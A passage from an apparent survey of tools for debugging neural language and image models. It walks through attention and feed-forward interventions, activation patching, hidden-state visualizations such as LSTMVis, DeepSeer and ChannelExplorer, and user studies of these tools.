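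In a transformer, an attention weight leaves out the size and direction of the vector that the head moves. Suppose a head gives "wife" a weight of 0.8 and "he" a weight of 0.2, but the transformed vectors of the two words have lengths of 0.1 and 2. The head then adds a vector of length 0.08 from "wife" and one of length 0.4 from "he". An attention map would highlight "wife" even though "he" adds the longer vector, which is why the LM Transparency Tool also maps contributions. Contributions are only estimates, so a developer needs an intervention to find out whether the word or head mattered.

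### Overwriting attention

Seq2Seq-Vis lets the user replace the attention weights for one output word by selecting the word and clicking on the source words that should receive more weight. Strobelt and colleagues demonstrate this on the model that reads dates letter by letter. When the model writes the last digits of the year, its attention is split between two neighbouring input positions, and the user can direct the attention to one of them. The tool then shows the old and new outputs together.

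If the user's weights change a wrong year to the right one, the attention at that position can control the digit, and the model can produce the correct answer from the states it already has. But the split may not have caused the error. The encoder might have stored the digit in an unusual place, and the user's weights might only have worked around that. As in the "dunkel" case, where forcing a word restored "dark", a successful change is better evidence of a possible repair than of the error's cause.

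If the output stays the same, attention could still have caused the error. Jain and Wallace's results suggest that neighbouring states in a recurrent model often contain similar information, so moving the attention weight by one position may make no difference. For comparison, the developer can move the weight to a distant, irrelevant word. If that also has no effect, the model is probably getting the digit from another source, such as the part of the date it has already written.

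### Switching feed-forward updates on and off

*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for intervening in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. It treats each neuron's scaled output vector as a separate update to the hidden state. It lists the vocabulary tokens that each vector promotes most, to make the update readable.

For every layer, the user sees the most probable tokens before and after the feed-forward block, and the ten strongest updates out of roughly 4,000. The user can switch any update off, which sets its activation to zero, or on, which raises its activation to that of the strongest update in the layer. The change applies to all the text the model then generates. The user can also search for vectors by the words they promote.

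In the main example, GPT-2 continues "My wife is working as a" with "nurse", "teacher" or "waitress". Geva and colleagues searched for "software", "developer" and "engineer" and found two suitable vectors, one in layer 10 and one in layer 17. When they switched both on, the top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

This shows that the two vectors can push the model toward software jobs. It does not explain why the model predicted "nurse", because the researchers found the vectors by searching for a topic, not by tracing the original prediction. To investigate "nurse", a developer would switch off the strongest updates that promote it and check whether it is still the top prediction. Even if it no longer is, those updates might be responding to information that an attention head brought from "wife", and the developer would not see that head because LM-Debugger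 does not display attention.

Switching updates on can also cause side effects. Geva and colleagues selected five or six vectors each for positive and negative sentiment, and used them to control the sentiment of restaurant reviews. With the negative vectors on, one review of a breakfast continued with "were too heavy for the wrong type of food". This was negative, as intended, but no longer made much sense. An intervention strong enough to produce such text may change an answer by disrupting the model.

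LM-Debugger was built for GPT-2. For newer models, the circuit-tracer library offers similar control over features.

### Activation patching

Setting an activation to zero can put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. Activation patching reduces this risk by using a value from another run of the same model. It needs two similar prompts, one that produces the error and one that does not. The developer runs the model on the prompt that works and stores its activations, then runs it on the prompt that fails and replaces one activation with the stored value from the first run.

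Suppose a model reads "The contract was signed in Oslo and filed in Bergen. The contract was signed in" and answers "Bergen" with a lead of 0.8 over "Oslo". If "filed" becomes "stored", it answers correctly and "Bergen" trails by 1.2. The developer suspects a certain attention head and copies its output at the last position from the good run into the bad one. The lead falls from 0.8 to −0.4. The two runs were 2.0 apart and the patch moved the lead by 1.2, so it recovered 60% of the difference. (All these numbers are invented.)

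Patching the head's output is therefore enough to correct the mistake in this prompt, but the head may only be passing on a bad value from an earlier layer. To check, the developer can patch the head's inputs instead and let it compute its own output. If that also restores "Oslo", the fault probably lies earlier in the network. The developer can also copy the head's output from the bad run into the good one. If the good prompt now produces "Bergen", the head's output is also enough to create the error. If the first patch repairs the bad run but the reverse patch does not break the good one, this suggests that the model has another route to "Oslo" when given the good prompt's wording.

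The choice of prompts limits the conclusion because a patch can only reveal differences between the two runs. If a head favours "Bergen" equally in both, copying its output from one to the other changes nothing, even if the head contributes to the mistake. Tan and colleagues say that suitable pairs are often hard to construct for real failures, which is one reason they chose attribution instead. Rewriting a 12,000-token agent task so that only the relevant detail changes would be much harder than replacing "filed" with "stored".

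### Compensation by other components

In the "brother" example, removing head A should have reduced the lead from 0.8 to −0.1 if all other contributions stayed the same. But components in later layers read the residual stream, which no longer contains head A's output, so their contributions may change. If head B is in a later layer and its contribution rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the new lead is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, and the model still writes "brother". A developer who looked only at the output might wrongly conclude that head A had not mattered.

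The developer can detect this compensation by removing head A again while holding all later components at their original outputs. The lead should then fall to about −0.1, apart from the effect of the final rescaling step. The gap between −0.1 and 0.4 measures the compensation. If no other component responds, removing both heads should bring the lead to −0.4, which would confirm that either head can sustain the error without the other.

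Later components can also make the effect of a removal larger than predicted. If head B uses information that head A supplies, removing A might reduce B's contribution from 0.3 to zero and bring the lead to −0.4. The contribution in a graph predicts only the direct effect of a removal, while the result of an ordinary intervention also includes the changes in later components, so a mismatch between them does not by itself make the graph wrong.

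### A short test procedure

A developer can combine these checks as follows:

1. Predict the effect. Before changing anything, write down the component, the intervention and the expected lead, such as "removing head A will move the lead from 0.8 to about −0.1".
2. Intervene and measure the lead, not only the chosen word. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 leaves "brother" in first place but removes most of its advantage. If the result differs from the prediction, hold the later components fixed and repeat the test.
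3. Try a control component. Choose one of the same type in a nearby layer, with an output of similar size but a contribution to the lead close to zero. If removing it also produces "husband", the first result may have come from general disruption.
4. Repeat the test on similar inputs, both ones that the model gets wrong and ones that it gets right. With family relationships, these could include "He is her husband and she is his" and "She is his sister and he is her".

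The last prompt is particularly useful because its correct answer is "brother". If removing head A corrects the first sentence but makes the model write "husband" in this one, the head promotes "brother" in general, including where it is correct. Deleting the head would fix one error but introduce another, so the developer should instead look for what made it active after "wife".

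## When hidden states need to be inspected

Suppose the tests confirm that head A pushed the model toward "brother", and the developer now wants to know why the head was active after "wife". The head computes its output from hidden states, so the answer depends on what those vectors contained, and a graph of contributions does not show their contents.

Selective views take less time to read and help the developer choose a fix, such as widening the beam or disabling a head. However, they can reveal only the faults that their designer or scoring rule allows for. The five stages in Seq2Seq-Vis leave out the tokenizer, and pruning can remove a block that suppressed the right answer. A hidden-state view depends on fewer assumptions about what went wrong, so it can expose a fault that nobody was looking for, but the developer has much more to read and is more likely to see meaningless patterns.

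Most developers do not ask for the internal vectors first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, surveyed 38 people who build language models. More than 80% rated a view of overall performance on the training data as important or very important, and more than 70% said the same about finding the key samples and words. Only 63.2% gave those ratings to a view of how the model behaves across its layers, and interest in single neurons or other architecture-specific parts was lower still. However, the survey measured what developers expect to need, so it may miss needs that arise from faults they have not thought of.

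### LSTMVis

Strobelt and colleagues designed LSTMVis, first released in 2016, for people who build or train recurrent networks and want to know what the hidden states capture. It plots the text along the horizontal axis and draws a line for each dimension of the hidden state, meaning each number in the vector, to show how its value changes from word to word.

An early prototype used a heatmap instead. The team dropped it because colour conveys values less effectively than position, and because a heatmap emphasizes which dimensions are next to each other, even though their order is meaningless. The heatmap in LAMVI has the same weakness.

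The user begins with a guess about a stretch of text, for instance that the network keeps track of noun phrases. They mark a phrase and set a threshold, and the tool selects the dimensions that stay at or above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require these dimensions to be below the threshold just before or after it. The phrase in this example comes from the paper, but the values are invented:

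| Dimension | of | a | little | prince | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

For "a little prince", a threshold of 0.3 selects dimensions 1, 2 and 3. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes dimension 3. Limiting the selection to dimensions that switch on with the phrase also removes dimension 2, which was already active at "of", and leaves only dimension 1.

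The tool then searches the rest of the data for stretches of any length in which the selected dimensions are active. It ranks them by how many of these dimensions stay active throughout, breaks ties in favour of stretches with fewer other active dimensions, and lists the top 50. The user can colour the matches by part of speech or other labels. If the matches have nothing in common, the user revises the guess or abandons it.

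In a model trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, and selecting "has invited" returned verb phrases. This suggested that the hidden states distinguish the two types, but Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool cannot confirm such a hypothesis by itself. They therefore collected the active dimensions for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated dataset, and found that these dimensions were enough to separate the two types.

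Matching is necessary because coincidences are common among so many lines. The *Wall Street Journal* model had 650 dimensions. If each were active at random half the time, it would have a 1/2⁵, or 1/32, chance of being active for three words and inactive for the word on either side, so about 20 dimensions would fit the pattern by chance. Real values change more smoothly, so the true number will differ, but a developer should expect to find some dimensions that fit almost any phrase. There is no reason to expect dimensions selected by chance to become active together in other noun phrases.

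One user trained a network on a DNA sequence of 2.3 billion base pairs to predict where proteins bind. While using LSTMVis, he found two faults he had not been looking for. One layer was using very few of its available dimensions, and another contained artifacts from a poorly aligned convolutional layer. Neither fault was tied to a particular wrong prediction, so tracing backwards from a single output could easily have missed both. This is only one anecdote, but it is the clearest case here of a hidden-state view revealing unexpected faults.

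Strobelt and colleagues found the plot hard to read as a whole when it had more than 500 dimensions. They tried reducing the number of dimensions automatically, but the results lost their direct connection to the data and became harder to interpret. The hidden states in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model have 4,096 dimensions, about eight times that number.

### RNNVis and ActiVis

Two tools from 2017 and 2018 show summaries of the activations. RNNVis, by Ming and colleagues, is also for recurrent networks. According to *DeepSeer*, it groups similar parts of the hidden state into clusters called memory chips and displays the words associated with each cluster as a word cloud. The user forms a hypothesis from the cloud. For example, a cluster associated with "awful", "dull" and "worst" probably responds to negative opinions, and the user can check whether a misread sentence contains such words.

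The word clouds are easier to read than hundreds of lines, but they remove the words from their sentences. "Good" looks the same in a cloud whether it came from "a good film" or "not a good film". *DeepSeer* also points out that RNNVis does not show how the network moves from one state to the next, which is where an error in handling "not" would appear.

ActiVis, by Kahng and colleagues, starts from a diagram of the model's structure. The user opens one part of the network and compares its activations for examples that the model classified correctly and incorrectly. If the two groups have similar activations in an early layer but different ones in a later layer, the user can suspect that something between those layers matters to the error. The main display is a table of average activations for each class. An average of 0.5 could come from ten examples at 0.5 or from five at 0 and five at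 1, so the user still has to look at individual examples before deciding on a cause.

### Predictions after every word

*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states in recurrent neural networks* (Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf, 2021) describes a tool that connects every hidden state to a prediction. For each word in each test text, the tool records the state and computes what the model would output if the text ended there. It then projects all the states onto a plane and colours each point by this expected prediction. For film reviews, pink means negative, blue positive and grey uncertain.

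When the user selects a review, the tool draws its path through the plane and colours its words to match. A bar chart shows the distance between each state and the next. The user can set a threshold on these distances to label only the words that caused a large jump. To form a hypothesis, the user looks for a jump or change of colour that the text does not justify, then compares the review with others that pass through the same region.

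In one negative review, the expected prediction jumped to strongly positive when the model processed the name of the actress Kristy Swanson. Nothing in the sentence up to that point was favourable, so Garcia and colleagues conclude that the model was biased toward the name. A developer could test this by substituting an invented name and checking whether the jump disappears. In another negative review, the prediction was correct for the first half, then turned positive when the reviewer mentioned an actor and praised a different film. The review ended with "academy award winner", so there was no further text that could change the prediction back.

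The coloured text alone would have revealed both errors. It has one colour per word, whereas the projection shows the states of all 100 reviews in the demonstration. The projection was more useful for a second model, which sorted news articles into five topics. When Garcia and colleagues coloured the points by their true topic instead of the predicted one, many articles about crude oil and grain appeared in the region that the model assigned to foreign exchange. A developer would not see that pattern by reading one article at a time.

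### Line charts and trajectories in Seq2Seq-Vis

An early design of Seq2Seq-Vis showed hidden states as line charts, following LSTMVis, whose four designers also worked on the later tool. The project's advisers rejected the charts as "too noisy for the given domain goals". The next design used small grey boxes to show how close each state was to its nearest neighbours, but the boxes varied little and did not help anyone form a hypothesis. In the final version, Strobelt and colleagues replaced the boxes with the most probable words at each position.

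This is direct evidence for selection, but only for one kind of work. The advisers wanted to find which stage had caused a bad translation, and a line chart of hundreds of dimensions does not separate the stages. LSTMVis, by contrast, was meant for discovering what the states represent.

Seq2Seq-Vis kept a reduced view of the hidden states. It projects the states for one sentence onto a plane, together with their nearest neighbours from the training data, and connects the sentence's states in sequence to form a trajectory. Because long trajectories are hard to follow, it also divides the plane into a three-by-three grid and shows, for each word, only the cell that contains its state. The team tried other ways of cropping the plane but found the more varied pictures distracting.

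The trajectory helped explain why an under-trained English–German model wrote "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart". The decoder's states alternated within a small region before moving on. After producing the phrase once, the decoder returned to nearly the same state as before, so it repeated the phrase. The list of predictions would show only that "in" was the most probable next word.

The repetition is visible in the output without a hidden-state view. The trajectory adds a likely mechanism, but it does not explain why the state did not record that the model had already written the phrase. Strobelt and colleagues suggest forcing a different word as a short-term fix and leave open how to prevent such loops.

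### Grouping states into a diagram

*DeepSeer* (2023) draws a recurrent network as a finite state machine. It records the hidden state after every word in the training data, reduces the number of dimensions, and turns each cluster of similar states into a node. In the main study, the hidden states had 256 dimensions and the diagram had 40 nodes.

A node's size shows how many training texts pass through it, and its colour shows the prediction that usually follows. Clicking a node shows the words associated with it. The tool draws any text as a path through the diagram and colours each word by the prediction at that point, as Garcia and colleagues' tool does. It also lists sequences of nodes that are frequent in misclassified training texts and absent from correctly classified ones.

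In a demonstration, a fictional developer investigates an insulting comment that a toxicity classifier labeled positive (non-toxic). The prediction turns negative at "ugly head" and back to positive at "quarters". The developer finds that 27 of the 28 training comments containing "quarters" are positive, and blames this imbalance. But about 92% of all the training comments were positive, so 28 random comments would include about 26 positive ones, and the count gives little reason to suspect the word. The developer's other explanation, that the network loses information about the insult as it processes later words, fits the visualization at least as well.

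The diagram is a simplified copy of the network. On three tasks, its predictions matched the network's for 99%, 97% and 85% of the test texts. The networks were wrong on about 11 or 12% of their test texts, so a diagram that matches 85% of the predictions could still disagree with the network on every error. Before using the path to explain a mistake, the developer should check that the diagram reproduces that mistake.

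The study compared *DeepSeer* with LIME, a common tool that estimates the importance of each input word without using the hidden states. Twenty-eight graduate students, 14 for each tool, explored a model for up to 30 minutes and then had 10 minutes to explain five misclassified texts.

| | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights about the model (whole group) | 53 | 21 |
| Reasonable explanations for the five errors (average) | 4.3 | 1.9 |
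| Words correctly blamed for the errors (average) | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed (average) | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Time spent on the five errors (average) | 9 min 9 s | 9 min 25 s |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 (median) | 5 | 4 |

The *DeepSeer* group explained more than twice as many errors as the LIME group in about the same time, but found the work more demanding. One participant described how the network classified a sports article correctly after the word "football", then switched to world news at "UK" and stayed there. Nobody using LIME described a sequence like this, because LIME treats the words separately.

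The study favours *DeepSeer* in two ways. LIME explains only single predictions, so its users were likely to have fewer insights about the whole model. Two of the researchers also established the correct explanations by inspecting the hidden states and the training data, so participants who had seen the states were more likely to reach the same conclusions.

The study also does not show how much the diagram helped apart from the coloured words. All 14 *DeepSeer* users found the word-by-word predictions useful. Eleven found the diagram useful, and four found it at least slightly overwhelming. A version without the diagram might have worked nearly as well, and the researchers suggest testing such variants. They also tried to include LSTMVis and RNNVis in the comparison, but could not run either on their models because both tools depended on outdated software.

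### Measuring what each word contributes at each layer

DeepNLPVis, the tool that Li and colleagues built after their survey, reduces a word's hidden state at each layer to a single measure of how much the final prediction depends on it. The measure approximates mutual information, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. To estimate it, the tool adds random noise to the state, runs the remaining layers and records the average change:

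$$\Delta s_i = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\frac{\phi(h_i^{(l)} + \varepsilon) - s}{\sigma_s}\right]$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state of word *i* at layer *l*, ε is the noise, φ is the layers after *l*, *s* is the original score for one of two classes, and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of that score. A large value means later layers rely heavily on the word. If the noise raises the score, the word supported the other class.

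The tool draws each word as a line running through the layers. The line is thicker where the word matters more, its colour shows which class the word supports, and it ends where the word stops mattering. Lines come together when the model combines words into a phrase. The same display works for recurrent networks and transformers, so a developer can compare the two.

An expert used the tool to examine BERT, an early transformer, after it had learned to classify film reviews. In the training sentences it still got wrong, he noticed that "superficial" stayed strongly negative until the last layer, where it became positive. The training data contained "a superficial way" with a positive label and "the superficial way" with a negative one. He also found that the model treated "dvd", a neutral word, as negative in every layer because it occurred in 39 negative sentences and 14 positive ones.

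The expert corrected the conflicting labels for "superficial" and one other word, and removed "dvd" and "subconscious" from the data. After retraining, the model correctly classified eight sentences it had got wrong. The display covered the training data, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would classify new reviews.

A different repair raised accuracy on the test set from 93.23% to 93.92%, or about 13 more correct sentences out of 1,821. The expert noticed that "love", "little" and "bad" contributed less than he expected in the last two layers, so he added a small trainable module to the last four. He used the display to decide where to add the module, but the extra training could also have improved accuracy for other reasons.

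The noise can create states that the model never produces on ordinary text. Setting an activation to zero can do the same. A high score therefore makes a word a good candidate for an intervention, such as removing it or changing its label, but doesn't confirm that the word is a cause.

### Activation views for image models

The newest example of this kind of view, *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2026), is for image networks whose layers produce channels, which are grids of activations that each respond to some visual feature. The user chooses a few classes, and the tool picks representative images, reduces every channel to one number per image, and shows three views of each layer. A scatterplot projects the images onto a plane, a matrix compares their most active channels, and a heatmap shows the summary value of every channel.

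The matrix uses the Jaccard similarity. If *A* and *B* are the sets of strongest channels for two images, then

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each set contains 100 channels and the two images share 60, the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. High similarity between images from different classes suggests that the layer does not separate those classes well.

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues looked at 50 images from the class "tiger cat" in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In the later layers, the hidden states for a small group of images were far from the rest. These images showed tigers, so their labels were probably wrong. A trace of one prediction would not have revealed this, because the model would be correct to recognize a tiger.

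Some channels in the network always responded to a corner or the border of the image, whatever it showed. Removing 74% of the channels in one late layer only lowered the network's score on 50,000 images from 0.500 to 0.498. Most of that layer was therefore unnecessary for average performance, which supports leaving much of a network out of a visualization. But the removed channels could still matter for some errors, since a channel that matters for one image in a thousand would hardly affect an average.

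All nine graduate students in a test identified white sharks and tiger sharks as the most similar pair of classes, but they split five to four on which class had the least consistent activations. The test did not compare the tool with another, and the researchers did not expect a single correct answer, so the results are better evidence that people read the displays in similar ways than that they reach a correct diagnosis.

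Users still have to select the tool's inputs carefully. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found that the matrix and heatmap become hard to interpret beyond about 50 images, whereas the scatterplot can hold about 500.

### How projections mislead

Many of these tools project hidden states onto a flat picture, which cannot preserve all the distances between vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Suppose four hidden states are all 1 apart. In three dimensions, they can sit at the corners of a pyramid with equal edges, but on a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance apart. If the projection places the four states in a square with sides of 1, the two diagonal pairs appear about 1.41 apart, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the states in those pairs differ more than the others.

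Garcia and colleagues used t-SNE, a popular method designed to keep close neighbours together, with much less weight given to larger distances. In one of their examples, a long pink line suggests a large jump between two states, but the bar chart of true distances shows a larger jump for a blue line. Someone looking only at the projection would have investigated the wrong word first.

Groups of points in a projection can also be misleading. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues show a point that is far from its class on the plane but close to it in the original space, and two clusters that overlap on the plane but are separable in the original space. When they projected the internal states of an image generator, points that were close together sometimes had no meaningful similarity.

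Their tool reduces the risk by clustering the original vectors and drawing an outline around each cluster on the plane. The projection and clustering can both change from run to run, so the user can repeat them from different starting points. A group that appears in only one run is a weak basis for a diagnosis. The similarity matrix avoids projection, but it compares summaries of the channels, which leave out where in the image each channel responded.

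Another remedy is to project the hidden states onto only one axis and use the other for position in the text, as Seq2Seq-Vis did for the date-conversion model. The paths for "March" and "May" stayed close through "Ma" and separated at the next letters. Position is exact, so only the gap between the paths needs checking against the distances between the original states.

### Choosing the next view

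When a selective view stops helping, the way it fails usually suggests another partial view that the developer can try before displaying every hidden state.

| Sign that the selective view has run out | Smallest hidden-state view to open | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The graph identifies a head or block, but not what information it passed on | The one state after that component, decoded into vocabulary tokens | Whether the wrong answer or a related word is already present |
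| The trace stops at an error node, or the right answer ranks unexpectedly low | The states at that position, decoded layer by layer | The layer where the right answer falls behind |
| Removing the displayed components barely changes the wrong token's lead | Distances between the states of the failing input and a similar one that works | The first layer with a clear difference |
| The output repeats itself or changes topic halfway | Predictions after each word, then the distances between states | A sudden change, or a return to an earlier state |
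| Similar errors have unrelated graphs | The nearest neighbours of the states for those errors | A shared word, label or format |
| Many unrelated outputs get worse after a change in training | A summary of activity in each layer | A layer that is mostly inactive or responds to every input in the same way |

In the "brother" example, the developer would start by decoding the states at the final "her". A 32-layer model with two states per layer has 64 states there, so listing the five most probable tokens for each gives only 320 entries to read. The LM Transparency Tool and InTraVisTo can both decode states this way, so developers working with transformers don't need the older recurrent-network tools.

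If "brother" is already ahead of "husband" before head A, the developer should look at earlier layers. If it moves ahead only after head A, the developer should next decode the state at "wife", since the head may have read it. Decoding is less reliable in early layers because the final matrix was trained to decode the last hidden state, so a meaningless list from an early layer is not a sign of a fault.

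The developer should open the same view for a few similar inputs that the model handles correctly. A strange cluster or sudden jump that also appears for those inputs probably did not cause the error. If it appears only in the failures, the developer can use it to make a prediction, such as "copying this state from the working input will rank 'husband' first", and test that prediction with activation patching. A full projection of many states is mainly worth making when the errors seem to share a cause that can't be found from any single example.

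## Evidence from people using debugging tools

Carefully choosing what a visualization shows helps only if people can use it to find faults in the model. To test this, a study has to give developers models with known faults and compare the visualization with a simpler alternative, such as the model's outputs and a notebook for running test code. The visualization works if developers using it find more of the real faults, or find them sooner, without making more false diagnoses.

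False diagnoses matter because developers waste time acting on them. Suppose developers using a new visualization report twelve faults, of which seven are real, while developers using a notebook report seven, of which six are real. Those using the visualization find one more real fault but make four more false diagnoses. If each false diagnosis leads to a day of retraining, the notebook may be the better tool.

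Much of the evidence for debugging views comes from case studies by their designers, such as the "dunkel" example for Seq2Seq-Vis. These studies show that someone who knows the tool well can reach a diagnosis with it, but not how often other people would succeed or whether they would be quicker without it. Satisfaction ratings can also mislead, because users may like a display that makes a wrong diagnosis look convincing.

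### Ratings of NMTVis

In 2018, Kuznecov asked 15 people to try NMTVis, the translation tool with attention-based scores and a beam-search tree. Eleven worked or studied at two institutes of the University of Stuttgart, one for language processing and one for visualization. Each participant received a link to the tool, which already contained a German Wikipedia article on autonomous driving with 92 sentences. Their tasks were to look for wrong translations, explore the alternatives and correct the errors, with no time limit. They then rated each view from 1 to 7, with these averages:

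| View | Effectiveness | Ease of understanding | Ease of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot of scores | 5.9 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Keyphrases | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Beam search | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Attention | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

The questionnaire also asked whether participants would prefer NMTVis to a traditional text-based system. On a scale where 4 is neutral, the average was 5.8 for documents of more than 100 sentences and 4.5 for those of fewer than 20. Participants had to imagine the comparison because the study did not include a text-based system. Kuznecov considered comparing people's correction times with a baseline but did not have time to run the experiment. The results also do not include how many errors participants found or missed.

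Participants rated the keyphrase panel the least effective, although correcting sentences rich in keyphrases had improved the model most in the automated experiments. However, participants were rating how well the panel helped them find errors, which is a different task from improving the model. The article may also have been a poor test, because its most frequent keyphrase occurred eight times and the next only three times. Munz and colleagues suspect that the panel would work better on a document with more specialized vocabulary.

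Participants described some practical problems in their written comments. Long sentences did not fit on the screen in the beam-search view, and one participant found the view extremely difficult to use because it had no undo function and no way to delete single words. Another pointed out that filtering sentences by score removes them from their paragraph, and a translator needs to see the paragraph to judge them.

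The 2021 paper on NMTVis reports a study with 11 participants, six from visualization and five from language processing. They used the same article and gave similar ratings, with 5.9 for the effectiveness of the score plot and 4.4 for the keyphrase panel. These are probably the 2018 answers without the four participants from outside the two institutes, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Munz and colleagues leave a comparison with manual translation and a study with the tool's intended users to future work.

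### Planted faults in an image classifier

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) counted the faults that 18 machine-learning practitioners found when given a classifier for ten bird species. Each practitioner had an hour to decide whether the classifier was ready for use and what to improve.

The researchers had planted the faults through their choice of images. A cactus appeared in every training image of a Gila woodpecker and in no other training image, so the model learned to rely on the cactus and failed on test images without one. Hooded mergansers appeared with water in both the training and the test images. The model relied on the water but still gave the right answer, so its accuracy did not reveal the fault.

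The tool had a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often the model mistakes each class for each other class, and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction. It also listed, in words, the features the model used, such as "cactus". To produce this list, crowdworkers described what the saliency maps highlighted, and a program looked for combinations of features strongly associated with a predicted species. Participants could then check, for example, what share of the images classified as Gila woodpeckers contained a cactus. The tool did not display hidden states.

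Participants scored one point for identifying a fault and a suitable way to correct it, and half a point for the fault alone. The average was 3.5, and the most experienced participants scored up to 7. About two thirds searched successfully. Participants without computer vision experience generally found fewer faults, and some did not know where to start. Three experienced participants found fewer than two faults because they did not want to examine the model's features or were looking for a different kind of problem. The published charts leave these three out, which makes the results look better than they were.

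The researchers let participants explore freely, then helped them by discussing four specific failures. Most participants did not think to look for faults behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them. Some found such faults by accident while investigating a visible error, when they noticed that the saliency maps for correctly classified birds also highlighted the background. Participants had more trouble explaining a rare error, in which the model classified a single lesser goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker. Only two proposed a plausible cause.

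Some diagnoses were wrong. One participant decided after a few images that the model relied too much on colour for most species, found more images that seemed to confirm this, and did not look for other faults. Others assumed that any feature the model used in correct predictions was good, so they blamed the features it used in its mistakes. The scoring system gives points for correct diagnoses but deducts none for wrong ones, so a participant could score highly despite making many wrong diagnoses.

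Everyone used the same tool, so the study cannot show how many faults they would have found without it. Balayn and colleagues compare the results with 18 earlier interviews, in which most practitioners did not check their hypotheses. However, those interviews concerned a hypothetical scene classifier, and the change of task could explain some of the difference. The study also did not test the proposed corrections. Five participants suggested adding classes, such as separate ones for red male and yellow female pine grosbeaks, but nobody retrained the model to see whether this would help.

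### Summaries of reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A developer can look for the mistake in this text, but it may be very long. A small DeepSeek model produced more than 15,000 tokens on average for mathematical questions. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses another language model to divide the trace into labelled phases and summarize them. It shows the phases either as nested boxes, read from top to bottom, or as a timeline, read from left to right. The user can open a phase to see its parts and then the original text. This is a selective view of what the model wrote, and it shows none of the network's components.

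Four experts first tried three prototypes and the raw text. All four read the summaries first, then opened only the details they wanted. The researchers dropped the third prototype, a diagram of linked nodes, because most experts preferred a clear reading order and its links crossed in dense traces.

In the main study, 18 people with various backgrounds, some outside computing, used both remaining displays and the raw text. They understood the model's reasoning more accurately and reported less effort with either display than with the text. This is stronger evidence than the ratings of NMTVis because the study compared the displays with a plain alternative. Differences between individuals also matter less because the same people used every version.

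However, the study measured how well people understood the reasoning, not whether they could find a fault in it. Suppose a model copies 17 as 71 during a long calculation. A summary such as "adds the three amounts" would be the same with or without the mistake, so a participant could describe the model's strategy perfectly without ever opening the passage that contains the wrong number.

The trace may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Felder and colleagues make no claim about how accurately it represents the model's internal processes. A developer who finds a mistake in the text should therefore correct it, let the model continue from there and check whether the answer changes.

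### iNNspector and the case for a broad tool

Spinner and colleagues argue for one general debugging system. They criticize methods such as LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation because these explain single predictions and usually cannot connect an error to a fault in the architecture. These methods also need an input to explain. For example, when Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a traffic light, these methods could have revealed the problem in advance only if the test data had included pictures of the moon.

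Their objection to specialized visual tools, such as Seq2Seq-Vis, is milder. They accept that detailed insights require specialization and call it "not a shortcoming". But they say a tool built for one kind of model or task is seldom useful for another, so developers cannot rely on it in their everyday work.

The iNNspector system records weights, activations and sample data during training and organizes them in three levels. The top level is a tree that links each model version to the versions developed from it. Opening a version shows its layers, and opening a layer shows its neurons and weights. The developer can apply a tool, such as a histogram, to a part at any level where it makes sense. The system can also colour the parts whose values are unusually skewed or spread out, which gives the developer somewhere to start.

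In one of the paper's examples, a developer is debugging a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. The developer cannot get both good reconstructions and a suitable distribution of the compressed values. The colours highlight two layers with skewed activations, and a histogram shows that the values are never negative. The layer diagram shows the cause: the developer had mistakenly added a function that turns negative numbers into zero. A contribution graph for one image would show which values mattered to the output, but would give the developer little reason to notice that negative values were missing.

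Even iNNspector's neuron view draws only the largest weights, the neurons they connect, and the neurons with the ten highest or lowest average activations. The tool also needs a lot of storage. The 18 small image models in the paper, with eleven saved versions of each, took up about 70 gigabytes.

Four people took part in the evaluation, two of whom had also been interviewed about what the system should do. They worked with models trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The two main tasks were to choose and improve a classifier, and to balance two training goals in an autoencoder. All four completed both tasks, in 22 to 40 minutes, with help from the researchers when they asked for it. The fastest participant was also the least experienced and analysed the models less deeply than the others, so a short time does not always mean a better search.

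In an optional third task, the fault was an unwanted function in the model. The researchers supplied a corrected version and asked participants what had changed and why the change solved the problem. Participants compared the two architectures and found the difference, but did not see much improvement in the corrected model. The task shows that people can spot a change between two diagrams, but it is weak evidence that they could find the same fault without a corrected version for comparison.

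All four participants rated the time iNNspector saved compared with their usual way of working as high or very high, but they relied on memory and did not repeat the tasks with their usual tools. The researchers had also trained and loaded the models beforehand. One participant worried about mental overload because the system shows more at once than a notebook does, and another saw no saving in effort over ordinary statistical evaluation. Three asked for a confusion matrix, which the system lacked at the time.

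### Whether narrower tools are faster

The usual argument for a narrower tool over a broad one is that it is quicker to read when the developer already knows the task. For example, a developer who suspects the beam search needs to see the discarded translations and doesn't need a tree of model versions.

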